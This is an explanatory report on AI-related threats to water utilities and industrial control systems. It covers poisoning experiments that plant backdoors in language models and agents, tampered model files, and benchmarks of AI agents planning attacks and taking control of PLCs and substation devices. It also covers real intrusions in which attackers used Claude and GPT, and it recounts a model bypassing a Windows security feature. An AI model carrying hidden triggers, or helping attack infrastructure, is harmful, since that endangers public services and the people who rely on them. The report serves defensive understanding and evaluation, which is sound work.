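*Poisoned documents*, like the one in Thapa and colleagues' example, leave the model's weights unchanged, so the utility can stop the bad advice by removing the document, provided nobody has copied the advice elsewhere. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) mentions a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have leaked data through the documents used to guide its answers. Smith and Ingram work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre.

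*Misleading inputs* at run time change neither the model nor its sources. In 2013, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the difference, and an image classifier labelled it an ostrich. The false grid readings are also misleading inputs, since the state estimator itself works as designed. They become a training problem only if the utility later trains a model on them.

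### The 250-document experiment

In the pump example, more clean data reduced the effect of the poisoned data. Researchers long assumed that the same was true of large language models, and usually measured poisoned data as a share of the training data. At a share of 0.1%, an attacker would have to supply about 155,000 documents of ordinary length to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That seemed impractical, and it suggested that larger models would be safer.

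Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

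The team tested a harmless backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. They compared how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 on their scale as a success.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200.

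| Model size | Approximate training text | Share of the text that 250 documents made up |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

Training the larger model on more than 20 times as much clean text made no difference. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The pump detector cannot do this because it averages its readings, so a false reading counts for less as accurate ones accumulate. A language model, by contrast, can learn a rare rule separately from everything else.

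Souly and colleagues also tested whether the result held when the attack taught the model something other than producing gibberish. They took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Fine-tuning may matter more to a utility, which is unlikely to train a language model from scratch but might pay a contractor to fine-tune one on its procedures. A few hundred bad examples could go unnoticed among many sound ones.

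The experiment leaves two large questions about whether poisoning could cause a dangerous failure rather than gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. They also did not know whether a more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned data.

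### From gibberish to actions

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both points on small AI agents that work through a command line. They poisoned only the first stage of training. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, which could have given the attacker control of a real machine.

The backdoor survived when 0.1% of the text was poisoned. In the most successful version, the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The largest agent, with 4 billion weights, ran the command in response to 92.7% of the test requests that contained the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 600 million. Clean training barely changed the largest agent's rate, which was 92.0% after the first of the later stages and 92.7% after the last.

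Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. A reported result of 92.7% could therefore reflect a success rate of only about 8% per attempt. They chose this measure because a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker would need only one success.

At 0.1%, this experiment also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. At that dose, the agent ran the command for 1.4% of requests, against 20% for a comparable agent with the full dose. They had the resources for only one training run at the lower dose, so the exact figure is uncertain.

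The two studies are compatible, but the 2026 experiment does not confirm that 250 documents are enough to make an agent do something dangerous. The number needed probably depends on the behaviour, the trigger, and how often the attacker needs the backdoor to work. Hu and colleagues did not test models as large as current commercial ones, and their backdoor always produced the same command. A backdoor that required an agent to adapt a harmful action to a particular facility might be harder to insert.

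Earlier work had suggested that clean training does not reliably remove backdoors. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), poison making up 0.01% to 0.1% of the first-stage data could survive later training. Souly and colleagues still considered the older evidence inconclusive, partly because some of it came from models trained on too little text for their size, or from backdoors added only after the first stage. The 2026 result is stronger because the team followed the backdoor all the way from raw text to working agent.

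### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Poison that lowers a model's quality in general is a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage depended on ε, the poisoned share of the data, roughly as

damage ≈ C × εᵃ

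where C and a are constants fitted to the results. A standard argument says that a should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the model away from its best setting by a distance proportional to ε. Near the best setting, performance is almost flat, like the bottom of a bowl, so the loss grows with the square of the distance. Reducing the poison a thousandfold should then reduce the damage a millionfold.

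However, the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of its training. Halder and colleagues trace this to rare, extreme examples. Learning from these examples gives a model useful information but also gives the poison more influence. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, with one plausible setting for how common extreme examples are, the exponent a is 3/2 when data is plentiful and 2/3 when it is limited. With limited data, a thousandfold reduction in poison therefore cuts the damage only a hundredfold.

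A utility has a fair chance of noticing this kind of damage because the model gets worse at its normal work. A backdoor does not necessarily make the model worse. Hu and colleagues trained poisoned agents with 4 billion weights that averaged 58.5% on general tests after the first stage, compared with 58.3% for the clean agent. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the attacker's command.

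Random testing is unlikely to find the trigger. If it appears in one of every 100,000 possible test cases, a utility that runs 10,000 tests has about a 10% chance of encountering it at least once. Someone must then recognise that the response was wrong. More testing helps find common faults, but an attacker can choose a trigger rare enough to be missed.

Hu and colleagues recommend that developers screen their training data, but expect some poisoned text to get through because it can look like ordinary prose. They consider it more practical to monitor what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually try to run a command, and separate software can block it or ask a person to confirm it. At a water utility, such software could refuse any pump speed outside the engineers' limits, but it would not catch a harmful command within them.

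### Tampered files and what a signature proves

An attacker can tamper with a finished model without poisoning its training data, either by changing the weights directly or by hiding ordinary malicious software in the model file. Both methods require the ability to replace the copy that the operator uses. Stealing the weights is not enough, because it only gives the attacker a copy to study.

Many developers build on models they download from public platforms. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the best-known of these platforms. The files exploited a common storage format that can run code when a user opens the model, so opening the file is enough to infect the computer, even if the model is never used to make a prediction. Platforms and software makers introduced safeguards, but malicious files of the same type were still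 turning up in early 2025.

Attackers can also target the software around a model. In late 2022, an attacker published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. Some computers installed the false package, which collected user names and private files.

Smith and Ingram advise organisations to check downloaded models with checksums or digital signatures. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The checksum is useful only if the operator gets the correct code from a source the attacker could not alter. A digital signature also gives evidence of who approved the file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature.

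Neither check, nor the comparison with an approved copy, detects a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier signed it. An attacker who controls the supplier's release system may also be able to get a malicious version signed. Smith and Ingram describe weaknesses in the release process for TensorFlow, another AI toolkit, that would have allowed an attacker to publish malicious versions.

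Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision so that it will fit on a small device, such as a controller at a pumping station. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once compressed. A utility should therefore test the version it will install, and the supplier should sign that version separately.

| Where the corruption enters | What a signature check reveals | What else could catch it |
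|---|---|---|
| Between a signing meter and the control centre | The reading has changed | Comparison with other meters |
| Inside the meter, before it signs | Nothing | Secured meters elsewhere, or a manual reading |
| In text that the supplier uses for training | Nothing, because the supplier signs the finished model | Data screening and limits on what the model may do |
| In the model file after the supplier signs it | The file has changed | Comparison with an approved copy |
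| In a model designed to misbehave after compression | Nothing, if the supplier signs the compressed version | Tests of the compressed version |

Provenance records trace data further back than a signature does, listing where it came from, who changed it and which models used it. If a utility discovers that its data historian held false readings for two weeks, good records show which models it must retrain. They cannot show that a reading was true when the meter took it. For a model trained on much of the public web, a record may correctly name millions of sources that no one has checked.

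These records are most useful after someone has found a problem, while signatures can stop an altered file from being installed. A utility needs both, as well as the fixed limits and secured meters that still work when a properly signed model is wrong.

### How far the results carry over to a utility

Smith and Ingram caution that many attacks in academic papers may fail under real operating conditions. They consider breaking into the computers around an AI system more practical than calculating subtle changes to its inputs. An intruder who can already write to a utility's data historian may have little reason to poison a forecasting model's training data and wait for the next retraining if the same access allows him to stop the pumps immediately.

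Poisoning would make more sense for an attacker who wanted the effect to last after losing access, or who could reach many utilities through one supplier. The 250-document result is mainly relevant to the second kind of attacker, who could put text on the public web without entering any utility's network and wait for a model developer to collect it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to affect about 0.27% of a common training set, more than the 0.1% in the 2026 experiment. That figure is an upper estimate, and the attacker would still have to get past the developer's filters.

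The text can harm a town's water supply only if the utility uses a model descended from the poisoned one, the trigger appears in the utility's work, and the model has enough control for its response to matter. Gibberish from an office assistant is a nuisance, but an agent that can run commands on a computer connected to SCADA is a much more serious risk, which is a good reason not to give it that access.

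Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested a demand forecast, a fault detector or a medical model, so their language-model results are weak evidence about the smaller predictive models that utilities more often use in their plants. In the simple pump detector, the outcome depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than on the number of false readings. Other detectors may respond differently. A utility can test its own by adding false readings to a copy of its data and retraining a test version.

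This evidence does not show that anyone has poisoned an AI model at a working utility. The malicious files that Smith and Ingram cite came from a public platform, and researchers carried out the poisoning experiments as tests. The public notices about the 2026 attacks on American water utilities describe altered settings and control files, not corrupted AI models. A real case could be hard to recognise, because staff might blame a poisoned forecast on unusual weather. A utility could tell the difference only if it had kept its original readings and an approved copy of every model it installed.

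## Laboratory tests of AI models against industrial control systems

An attacker can also use an AI agent against a utility's pumps without targeting the utility's own AI. The agent would have to plan a route through the network, get a controller to accept its commands, and keep the equipment in a harmful state long enough to do damage. Researchers and security firms tested AI models on these steps in 2026. Most tests covered only some of the steps, and a model that plans well may still fail to control the equipment.

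Human attackers have also often failed to cause damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), which draws on an incident review by the security company Kaspersky, describes two contrasting cases. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder held refrigeration valves open until liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants, could spread by USB stick, but its author never wrote the part meant to open a valve. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but most attackers lack the engineering knowledge to tell which commands will break a particular machine. The worry is that AI could supply that knowledge.

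### Planning an attack

In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a test of how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems such as water treatment and electricity distribution. Six were frontier models, the most advanced available, and four were open-weight models, two of them American. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told each model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the available actions and the goal. The model had to put the actions in a workable order, and Frenos checked in a simulation whether the plan would reach the goal.

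Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the study's 16,980 tests into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 complete plans and 576 simulated runs. The headline success rates are for the complete plans.

| Models in the Frenos test | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
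| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the plans evenly, each model wrote 252, which is too few to rank the top three against one another but enough to separate them from the rest. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell why half of the frontier models did much worse than the other half. The weaker half may have been less capable or may have refused more often.

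Frenos distinguished between coverage, the share of attack routes that a model solved at least once, and consistency, the share of all its attempts that worked. Coverage matters more to an attacker who can retry. If attempts were independent, a model with a 36.2% success rate would produce at least one workable plan in three attempts about 74% of the time (1 − 0.638³). Attempts are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a network once may misread it again. The attacker also has to identify which plan works. Frenos had a simulator for this, but an attacker without one would have to try the plans on the real plant, where any failure could alert the staff.

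Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have, according to Yeni Şafak. Frenos says its test did not show a model finding a target or carrying out an attack without human direction. Intruders who used the AI model Claude against a Mexican water utility in January never got into the utility's control systems.

### Getting a device to obey

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks involving digital substations, where the devices that protect and control a power grid exchange standardised messages over a network. Thirty tasks involved reading configuration files, 30 analysing recorded network traffic, and 21 working with a software imitation of a live substation device, which nobody defended. Each model received a goal and either a file or a network address. When a task required a change to the device, a separate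 program checked whether the device's internal state had changed, so a model could not pass just by claiming success.

The models were good at reading, and GPT-5.1 passed 95.7% of the configuration tasks even without special tools. Tasks on the live device were much harder unless the team also supplied software that turned simple requests into correctly formatted substation messages.

| Model | Live-device score without the tools | Live-device score with the tools |
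|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

The models could use the vocabulary of the substation standard but had trouble applying it. They often tried to change a field that only reports a device's status, or failed to follow the strict message order that a protocol requires. The tools removed much of that difficulty, and someone only has to write such tools once. The paper's overall averages do not quite match its results for individual models, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

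Some of the live tasks only required the model to obtain information. In the others, the model succeeded when the imitation device accepted a new setting. The device was not connected to a power grid, so the 98.1% score does not measure the model's chance of causing a blackout.

A real intrusion takes many such steps in a row. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built two cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attacks. One requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power they used during an attempt, or roughly

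performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

where a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount, b. If a model completed four steps on a given budget and six on ten times as much (invented numbers), it should complete about eight on a hundred times as much. AISI found no point at which the gains stopped. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model, although each further gain requires ten times the computing power.

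### Booz Allen's model factory

The American technology company Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on physical equipment in its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The laboratory simulates a factory with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The company published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026.

Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the AI models tested met every objective across eight scenarios. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the network's outer boundary to acting inside the industrial control zone. In another scenario, a model found a robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it.

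According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the operators gave the models only the boundaries of the subnetworks, with no code, engineering documents or advice on OT. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) says they also gave general directions. The attacks were not fully autonomous. InfoCom reports that the models had to stop for human approval before exploiting any weakness or taking any action with a physical effect.

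The SCADA test is the clearest example of a model recovering from a mistake. The model first altered the wrong version of the operators' interface, so nothing changed on their displays. It then checked which sessions were active, found the version in use and took over the control-room screen.

The same model found a SCADA gateway with live, authenticated sessions to fourteen OT devices, including every PLC it had identified. An intruder who controlled the gateway would not have to break into each device separately, and could send commands to the pumps and other equipment while showing operators false readings. The model's output mentioned this possibility, but *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, notes that the model did not deceive an operator with false measurements.

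Meeting all eight objectives is also less conclusive than it sounds. A model that succeeded in 69% of attempts would still meet eight objectives in a row about 5% of the time (0.69⁸), and a perfect record would be easier to achieve if the model had several attempts at each objective. Eurasia Review points out that Booz Allen chose the objectives and the setting, and that other researchers would need to repeat the test to show how widely the results apply. They cannot repeat it exactly because Booz Allen declined to name the two frontier models it used.

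Both firms sell security services. Booz Allen promoted a product called Guile in a September press release about AI attackers, and Frenos sells a simulated penetration-testing platform for industrial plants, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*. Their commercial interest is a good reason to want the model names and the full record of attempts, though it does not make the findings false.

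### From an accepted command to a lasting effect

Moving a robotic arm is a physical effect, but a continuous process such as water treatment can resist interference. If an intruder switches a pump on, the PLC may switch it off a moment later because its sensor shows the tank is full.

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI agent that could already reach a PLC over a network overcame this resistance. They used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers and connected each to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heating process, a heated tank whose level also had to be controlled, and four linked tanks. The simulation sent the PLC sensor readings and responded to its commands as a real plant would.

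The agent received the PLC's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings. It was not told which protocol the PLC used, which stored values controlled which equipment, or how the control program worked. It had ordinary programming tools and public software for communicating with PLCs, and was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

A run succeeded if the agent kept the process in the harmful state for 30 consecutive seconds. In the single tank, for example, the water had to stay above 85% of capacity. Zhou and colleagues scored the runs from independent recordings rather than the agent's own claims. They had already checked, for every combination of PLC and process, that the process stayed stable for an hour without interference and that a script with full knowledge of the system could reach the goal, so the failures were not due to an impossible task.

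Five models each tried all 16 combinations three times, for 240 runs in total.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 | 49 |
| Read valid data | 142 | 49 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 4 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

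Agents mostly failed either before they could read the PLC or after they had changed a relevant value. They rarely failed in between because Zhou and colleagues had deliberately set up the PLCs to accept changes, so an agent that could read the data could usually alter it too.

Whether agents failed early depended heavily on the PLC. They read valid data from two of the PLCs in 118 of 120 runs, but from each of the other two in only 12 of 60. On one of the difficult PLCs, every agent found the communication service, but most could not set up a working connection. On the other, most never found the service. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got past these problems on either PLC.

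The later failures depended more on the process. Once agents had changed a relevant value, they reached the goal in 25 of 34 runs on the single tank but 11 of 33 on the four linked tanks. In the four-tank system, they had to keep one tank very full and another about half full, and changing one tank affected the others.

Results also differed greatly between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models succeeded in between 5 and 15 each. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and reached the goal in 38 of those. The other models together changed a relevant value in 97 runs and reached the goal in 37. Most of the models had difficulty controlling an unfamiliar process, but GPT 5.5 had almost none, at least on these fairly simple simulated plants.

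Even GPT 5.5 was not fully reliable. It succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but all three times with only nine of them. By Frenos's definitions, its coverage was 100% and its consistency was 79%.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the harmful states would damage equipment or interrupt the water supply. A real water tank could stay at 86% for half a minute without harming anyone, but half a minute of excess temperature might matter a great deal in another plant. Meeting the 30-second rule shows that an agent can hold a process in a state its operators do not want, which a single accepted command would not show.

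### How the test conditions affect the scores

The tests gave the models different amounts of help and opposition, so success rates from different tests cannot be compared, or multiplied to get the probability of a complete attack.

| Test | What the models started with | Physical equipment | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Details of the target, initial access, possible actions and a goal | None | No active defenders described |
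| CritBench | A goal, a file or address and, in some runs, special tools | None | None |
| Booz Allen | Network boundaries and perhaps general directions | Controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm | Firewalls, separated networks and security software |
| PLCBench | A PLC's address, a description of the process, a goal and live readings | PLCs only | The protection built into the control programs |

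Frenos gave its models information that a real attacker would first have to discover, so its results apply best to an attacker who has already stolen a plant's documents or spent weeks inside its network. Booz Allen's models had to discover much more for themselves, which makes that test better evidence of how models would perform against an unfamiliar plant.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of information directly by repeating 90 runs on the two easier PLCs and giving the agents more readings from inside the process. Among runs in which the agent changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% (38 of 86) to 64% (57 of 89). Readings that operators use to run a plant can also help an intruder disrupt it, so a utility that exports detailed OT data to its office network should make sure that access to the data doesn't include permission to change anything.

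*Tools and effort.* CritBench found that a poor score may reflect the software around a model rather than the model itself. In September, Booz Allen ranked 18 models on attacks against office IT networks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 and came 15th, 67 points behind the top model, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. When Booz Allen added software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled the top model.

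The limits on PLCBench runs may have lowered its scores in the same way. In 48 runs, an agent found the service on one of the difficult PLCs but never read any data, and in 40 of those it used all 100 allowed actions. AISI's results suggest a higher limit might have helped, though a model can also repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Zhou and colleagues also counted a refusal as a failure, so a low score doesn't always mean the model couldn't carry out the attack.

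CritBench's simulated device follows the published standards, but real protective relays run their manufacturers' own software and may respond differently. PLCBench used real PLCs, but its simulated tanks had no sticking valves or undocumented repairs. Such quirks could cause an agent that had learned the textbook version of a process to fail. However, a real plant may be easier to enter than a laboratory built by security specialists. The water utilities that attackers reached in July 2026, for example, had PLCs exposed directly to the internet.

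None of the accounts describes a security team trying to find and remove an AI agent while it worked. This matters most for the 16-minute run, whose outcome would depend on time to containment, the measure Thapa and colleagues recommended. An agent that fast could finish before staff found anyone with the authority to disconnect the network. But if security software can isolate a suspicious computer within a minute, the same agent may never reach the control zone.

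An agent also leaves traces while it searches for a method that works. In successful PLCBench runs, GPT 5.5 typically needed 38 actions, and the other models needed between 39 and 76. Many of those actions tried out connections or stored values, which might look unusual on a control network, where the same few computers normally exchange the same kinds of messages. Nobody has yet shown how often a utility's staff would notice in time.

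Human approval also makes the Booz Allen result harder to interpret. The supervisors were there to prevent accidents, but they may have also stopped actions that would have broken the equipment or exposed the intrusion. An agent without supervision might work faster but make more serious mistakes.

### Which defences slowed the models

Firewalls, separated networks and security software in Booz Allen's laboratory delayed or blocked some of the models' actions and sometimes flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. In other cases, the models switched to a different method or found another route.

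Anthropic had seen similar behaviour from a much older model. In a simulated attack on a water-treatment plant in the summer of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 used a tool it had been given to bypass a Windows security feature. When the tool failed, the model used another known technique, which worked. Blocking one technique may therefore delay an attack only briefly, though the delay is useful if someone is monitoring the system.

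Unfamiliar technology gives even less lasting protection. Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol. The agents then changed a relevant value in all 60 runs, compared with 137 of 240 on the physical PLCs. Among the runs that got that far, success rates were similar, at 50% and 55%. An obscure protocol kept agents out in many runs but did little to protect the process once they were in. CritBench's results suggest that giving agents a suitable tool could remove much of that obstacle.

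The Booz Allen models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, according to Help Net Security. Changing the default passwords would have blocked some of their attacks, as it would for a human intruder. Many industrial protocols do not check who is sending a command, so operators also need to restrict which computers can reach a PLC.

PLCBench also showed that the control programs protected each process against extreme values of a single measurement, but not against every harmful combination below those limits. The single tank's forced recovery began at 90% full, so an agent could hold the level above 85% without triggering it. In the heated tank, the recovery logic responded to a high water level but left the heater as the agent had set it.

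Zhou and colleagues recommend that PLCs reject changes that make no sense in the current state of the process. They also recommend a separate safety system, which an intruder cannot alter through the same PLC, to guard against dangerous combinations. They have not tested either measure against AI agents. A useful next experiment would be to repeat the same attacks with these protections in place and with operators who can intervene.

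Booz Allen's gateway needs a different remedy because its fourteen open sessions let one compromised computer affect both the equipment and the screens. A utility could block the computers that display readings from sending commands. It could also keep a few gauges that do not report through the gateway, so that an operator who doubts the screen can check the real level in the tank.

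## Intrusions in which attackers used AI

In January 2026, an intruder used an AI model in the office network of a Mexican water utility. Without being asked to look for one, the model identified a gateway to OT, much like the one in Booz Allen's laboratory. It then suggested a way in and tried a long list of passwords, none of which worked.

### The Monterrey water utility

The utility provides water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area. The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. According to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026), researchers at the security company Gambit Security learned what had happened only after they recovered material from servers the attacker controlled. Gambit asked Dragos, a specialist in industrial security, to examine the attack on the utility. Dragos'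 *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered artifacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

The attacker used models from two companies for different tasks. Anthropic's Claude took instructions, planned the intrusion, and wrote, tested and improved the tools. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and produced structured text in Spanish. Claude wrote one 17,000-line script that used only publicly known techniques, and kept revising it as steps failed.

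The attacker had asked Claude to explore the office network, which included a server that collected data from OT and let staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Nobody had told Claude about industrial systems, but it identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and found that a single password protected it. Claude read the supplier's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and others specific to the utility, and used the list in an automated attempt to log in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the OT.

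Accounts of the campaign disagree about the attacker and the dates. Dragos calls the attacker unknown and found no overlap with any group it tracks. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) attributes the campaign to a single operator with a financial motive, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mistakenly gives the dates of the whole campaign for the attack on the utility. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) correctly dates that attack to January and notes that Dragos published its findings on 6 May.

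The OECD entry classifies the case as an AI incident because of the stolen data, not because of any harm to OT. A count of AI attacks on water systems based on such a database would therefore include this case, even though no pump stopped.

The recovered files are strong evidence that the attacker used AI, and they show which steps the attacker used it for. A person set the tasks, so the files are not evidence of an AI attacking a utility by itself. Dragos says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure in any of its investigations.

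### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory with CISA, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy. It covers a widely targeted family of PLCs and lists water, energy, chemicals and food among the sectors attackers target most. The agencies make some of its claims more firmly than others.

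| How the agencies put it | What they say |
|---|---|
| Attackers are doing this | Searching for S7 controllers exposed to the internet, using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools, exploiting default or weak login settings, and reading and writing data on controllers |
| This is the likely purpose | Gathering information over a long period, refining techniques on particular models, and preparing for later disruption |
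| This could follow | Stopped processes, safety incidents, damaged equipment and effects on connected systems |

The advisory attributes no disruption to the campaign. The agencies say attackers wrote data to controllers, but suggest this may have been reconnaissance, a test or preparation. Holding a process in a harmful state takes more than changing a stored value, as the PLCBench runs showed.

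The agencies do not explain how they know that AI generated the scripts. At Monterrey, investigators had the attacker's files. A script found on a victim's computer is much weaker evidence, since a person can write code that looks like a model's or edit what a model wrote. The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish, such as an AI company's logs. Five agencies are unlikely to have made the claim carelessly, but outsiders cannot check it. The agencies also give no measurements to support their statement that AI "dramatically" reduces the time and expertise needed to write such tools.

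They advise operators to look for connection patterns that suggest an automated script rather than a person. This advice is useful whether a person or an AI wrote the script, so a match would not confirm that AI was involved.

The list of targeted controller models includes some designed for safety functions, so the separate safety systems that Zhou and colleagues recommend may also be targets.

### When investigators have to infer the use of AI

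The evidence from a later campaign is less complete. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied attackers whose targets between April and June 2026 included a transport organisation, Mexican ministries, and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. In one April intrusion, the attackers repeatedly failed to copy sensitive files, then worked through a numbered series of scripts, correcting errors as they went.

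Unit 42 considers this trial and error consistent with the use of a language model, though it is also consistent with an unskilled attacker. Better evidence came from one of the attackers' servers, where they had left a chat interface for language models open to the internet. Unit 42 concluded from both clues that the attackers had relied on AI to write the scripts that got around the problem.

Unit 42's account describes no access to operational technology. It also discusses Gambit's findings as background to this campaign, so Monterrey and the later intrusions may not be cases of two groups independently discovering the same method.

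### Attacks that did affect equipment

The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells equipment for separating networks. The count includes only publicly reported, deliberate attacks that delayed or stopped production, damaged equipment, or caused injury or environmental harm. An attack on office computers counts if it stops the factory. The count covers manufacturing, transport, heavy industry and similar operations, but not hospitals or telephone networks.

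Only seven of the 57 attacks affected oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining. Many more affected manufacturers and transport companies. The total is certainly too low, as Ginter and colleagues acknowledge, because many victims don't disclose attacks. It also counts incidents rather than sites, so a coordinated attack on dozens of towns could add just one. Peterson (2026) notes in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* that three incidents in the previous year's data had hit 600, 200 and 156 sites.

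Peterson finds that 23 of the 57 attacks were ransomware, in which criminals disable computers and demand payment. States carried out three, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, carried out 11. The remaining 20 had another or an unknown attacker. Ginter and colleagues believe that most of the unknown cases were ransomware too. If at least six of the 20 were, ransomware made up more than half of the attacks.

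The count sorts attacks by attacker, industry and country, not by whether the attacker used AI. In 65% of cases, the public reports lacked the detail to show how the attack affected operations, so they are unlikely to show whether a person or AI wrote the attacker's code. Ginter says in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* that people began to observe AI-automated attacks that year, but doesn't link any of the 57 attacks to them.

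In the spring of 2026, attackers affiliated with Iran also exploited OT at American drinking-water and wastewater systems and in some cases disrupted it, according to a joint advisory that EPA (2026) announced on 7 April. An update on 22 July to FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) added Siemens and Schneider Electric to the makes of controller that the agencies had seen attackers target. The August advisory does not attribute the AI-generated Siemens scripts to anyone, and the shared make of controller is not enough to link them to Iran.

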